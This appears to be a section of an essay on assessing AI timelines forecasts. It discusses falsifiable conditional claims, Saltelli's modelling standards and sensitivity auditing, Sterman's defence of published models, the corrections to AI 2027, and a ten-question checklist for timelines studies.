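A study can make a testable claim by naming a driver, stating a condition and saying what observation would overturn the claim. The safety team's driver is the doubling time. Its condition is the rule it found by scenario discovery, an uplift of at least 2 today and a doubling time of five months or less. In the 24 runs that meet this condition, across all three growth curves, the longest wait is 37 months. So the team can claim that if the condition holds, the Automated Coder will arrive by September 2029. The claim would be overturned if the condition held and the Automated Coder had not arrived by then.

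Timed tasks and two surveys could show by the middle of 2027 whether the condition holds. If it does, and September 2029 passes without an Automated Coder, the team was wrong about something specific. The growth may have levelled off or slowed more than the runs allowed, or an Automated Coder may need an uplift far above 32. The team can then repair the model, but it can't deny having made a claim.

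Another modeller could disprove a claim about a model sooner, possibly within an afternoon, by finding a plausible run that contradicts it. One more growth curve disproved the team's "always" claim about ten-month doubling times in much the same way.

A condition can protect a forecast from being proved wrong if nobody can check whether the condition was met. For example, "If AI develops good enough research taste, takeoff will be fast" is almost impossible to refute, because any slow takeoff can be taken as evidence that the taste wasn't good enough. The condition has to be something people can measure long before the result is due, and separately from it.

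### Standards for modellers

In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) asked modellers to mind their assumptions, hubris, framing, consequences and unknowns. Minding the assumptions mostly means varying all the uncertain inputs together and publishing the result. Hubris means adding detail in the belief that it brings accuracy. Their example of hubris is a model with 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, meant to show that buried nuclear waste would stay safe for a million years. One key quantity, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand, which made the rest of the detail irrelevant. The AI Futures Model has only 33 parameters, but one of them can move its date by two decades.

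Framing concerns who built the model and for what purpose. The AI Futures Project wants companies to slow down, and Anthropic, whose staff surveys supply some of the inputs, sells AI. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but readers should know about them. By consequences, they mean the harm that numbers can do, as when models made risky financial products look safe before the crash of 2007 and 2008. On unknowns, they want experts to be willing to tell a politician that a question has no numerical answer, which may be the right reply to a question about how long an AI takeoff would last.

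Saltelli had earlier helped develop a stricter check called sensitivity auditing, which covers the whole process of producing a number as well as the arithmetic. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2013) set out seven rules for it in *What do I make of your latinorum?*, a title borrowed from a character in an Italian novel who accuses a priest of hiding behind Latin. An auditor should:

1. check whether the mathematics is there to impress people;
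2. hunt for assumptions that nobody has stated;
3. check whether anyone has shrunk or inflated the uncertainty in the inputs to get a convenient answer;
4. find the sensitive assumptions before critics do;
5. make the work open to inspection;
6. ask whether the sums answer the right question, as well as whether they are right;
7. vary all the assumptions together.

*AI 2027* broke the fourth rule, because the public learned from titotal, rather than from the forecasters, how little the forecast's curve depended on its starting point. The sixth rule is the hardest for timelines studies in general, because even a perfect estimate of the median year would not tell the safety team how likely arrival is within a particular window. Meeting these standards also takes time that a forecaster may not have. Lifland and colleagues rushed out their November update because they thought the subject was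 urgent, and warned that it might contain errors. That was defensible, provided they correct any errors as publicly as they announced the forecast.

### In defence of a flawed model

People without a computer model still use a mental one. Sterman (1985), in *A Skeptic's Guide to Computer Models*, points out that mental models are flexible but hard for anyone else to examine, and that people are bad at working out what their own assumptions imply. On this view, a flawed published model is better than a flawed hunch because other people can examine it and find the flaw.

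The *AI 2027* timelines model is good evidence that outsiders can correct a published model in a way they couldn't correct an unpublished intuition. Lifland told AXRP that an outside reader, Peter Johnson, pointed out problems before titotal did, and the group rebuilt the model. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were describing "huge weaknesses" in their own use of time horizons and offering two replacements.

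Sterman also writes that, in practice, many models are so complicated and badly documented that nobody can examine them, and that people use them to lend authority to an argument, to justify a decision they have already made, or to have something to blame when a forecast fails. The defence therefore covers only models that outsiders can examine.

It also works better for specialists than for the public. titotal complained that people were making serious life decisions based on a toy model. Defenders replied that most of those decisions were sensible hedges, and that doing nothing is also a bet. Both points are fair, but a correction seldom reaches as many people as the story it corrects. *AI 2027* added a note at the top explaining that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year and that their medians were later, but only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

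Critics also need to write scenarios of their own. Lifland and his coauthors offered prizes for alternative scenarios, and he was disappointed by how few good ones came in. Half a dozen rival scenarios with different dates would have given readers a range of outcomes to compare, as an ensemble does for a modeller, and made it harder to quote any one of them as the forecast.

### Ten questions for any AI timelines study

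A reader can ask most of these questions without running the model. The first and third adapt Sterman's advice to distrust anyone who sets out to model a whole system instead of a problem, and to ask which quantities the model calculates and which the modeller entered.

| Question | What a good answer looks like |
|---|---|
| 1. What problem is the study for? | The authors name a decision and who has to make it. "Understanding the future of AI" is too broad. |
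| 2. Which figures are forecasts? | The authors label each headline figure as a forecast or as the result of stated assumptions, and the title matches the text. |
| 3. What does the model calculate, and what did the modeller supply? | There is a list. For each supplied quantity, such as chip growth, the authors explain what could change it and whether they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. |
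| 4. Which milestone, which statistic and whose settings? | The authors define the milestone, distinguish the mode from the median, and compare old and new forecasts on the same basis. |
| 5. Where do the ranges come from? | Each has a source, the authors chose it before seeing the results, and at least one value comes from somebody who disagrees with them. |
| 6. Did the equations change, or only the numbers? | The authors ran at least two structures that behave differently, including one where progress levels off, and report them separately. |
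| 7. Which assumption drives the result? | The authors name it, found it by varying inputs together, and show whether the ranking survives different ranges. |
| 8. Does any percentage come from counting runs? | Counts appear as counts. Where there are probabilities, the authors say whose they are and how other people's would change the result. |
| 9. What does the study rule out? | At least one plan fails, or one common belief becomes hard to hold, under a condition that the authors state. |
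| 10. What would show that it is wrong, and by when? | The authors give an observation and a date, publish the code, and list the errors that outsiders have found so far. |
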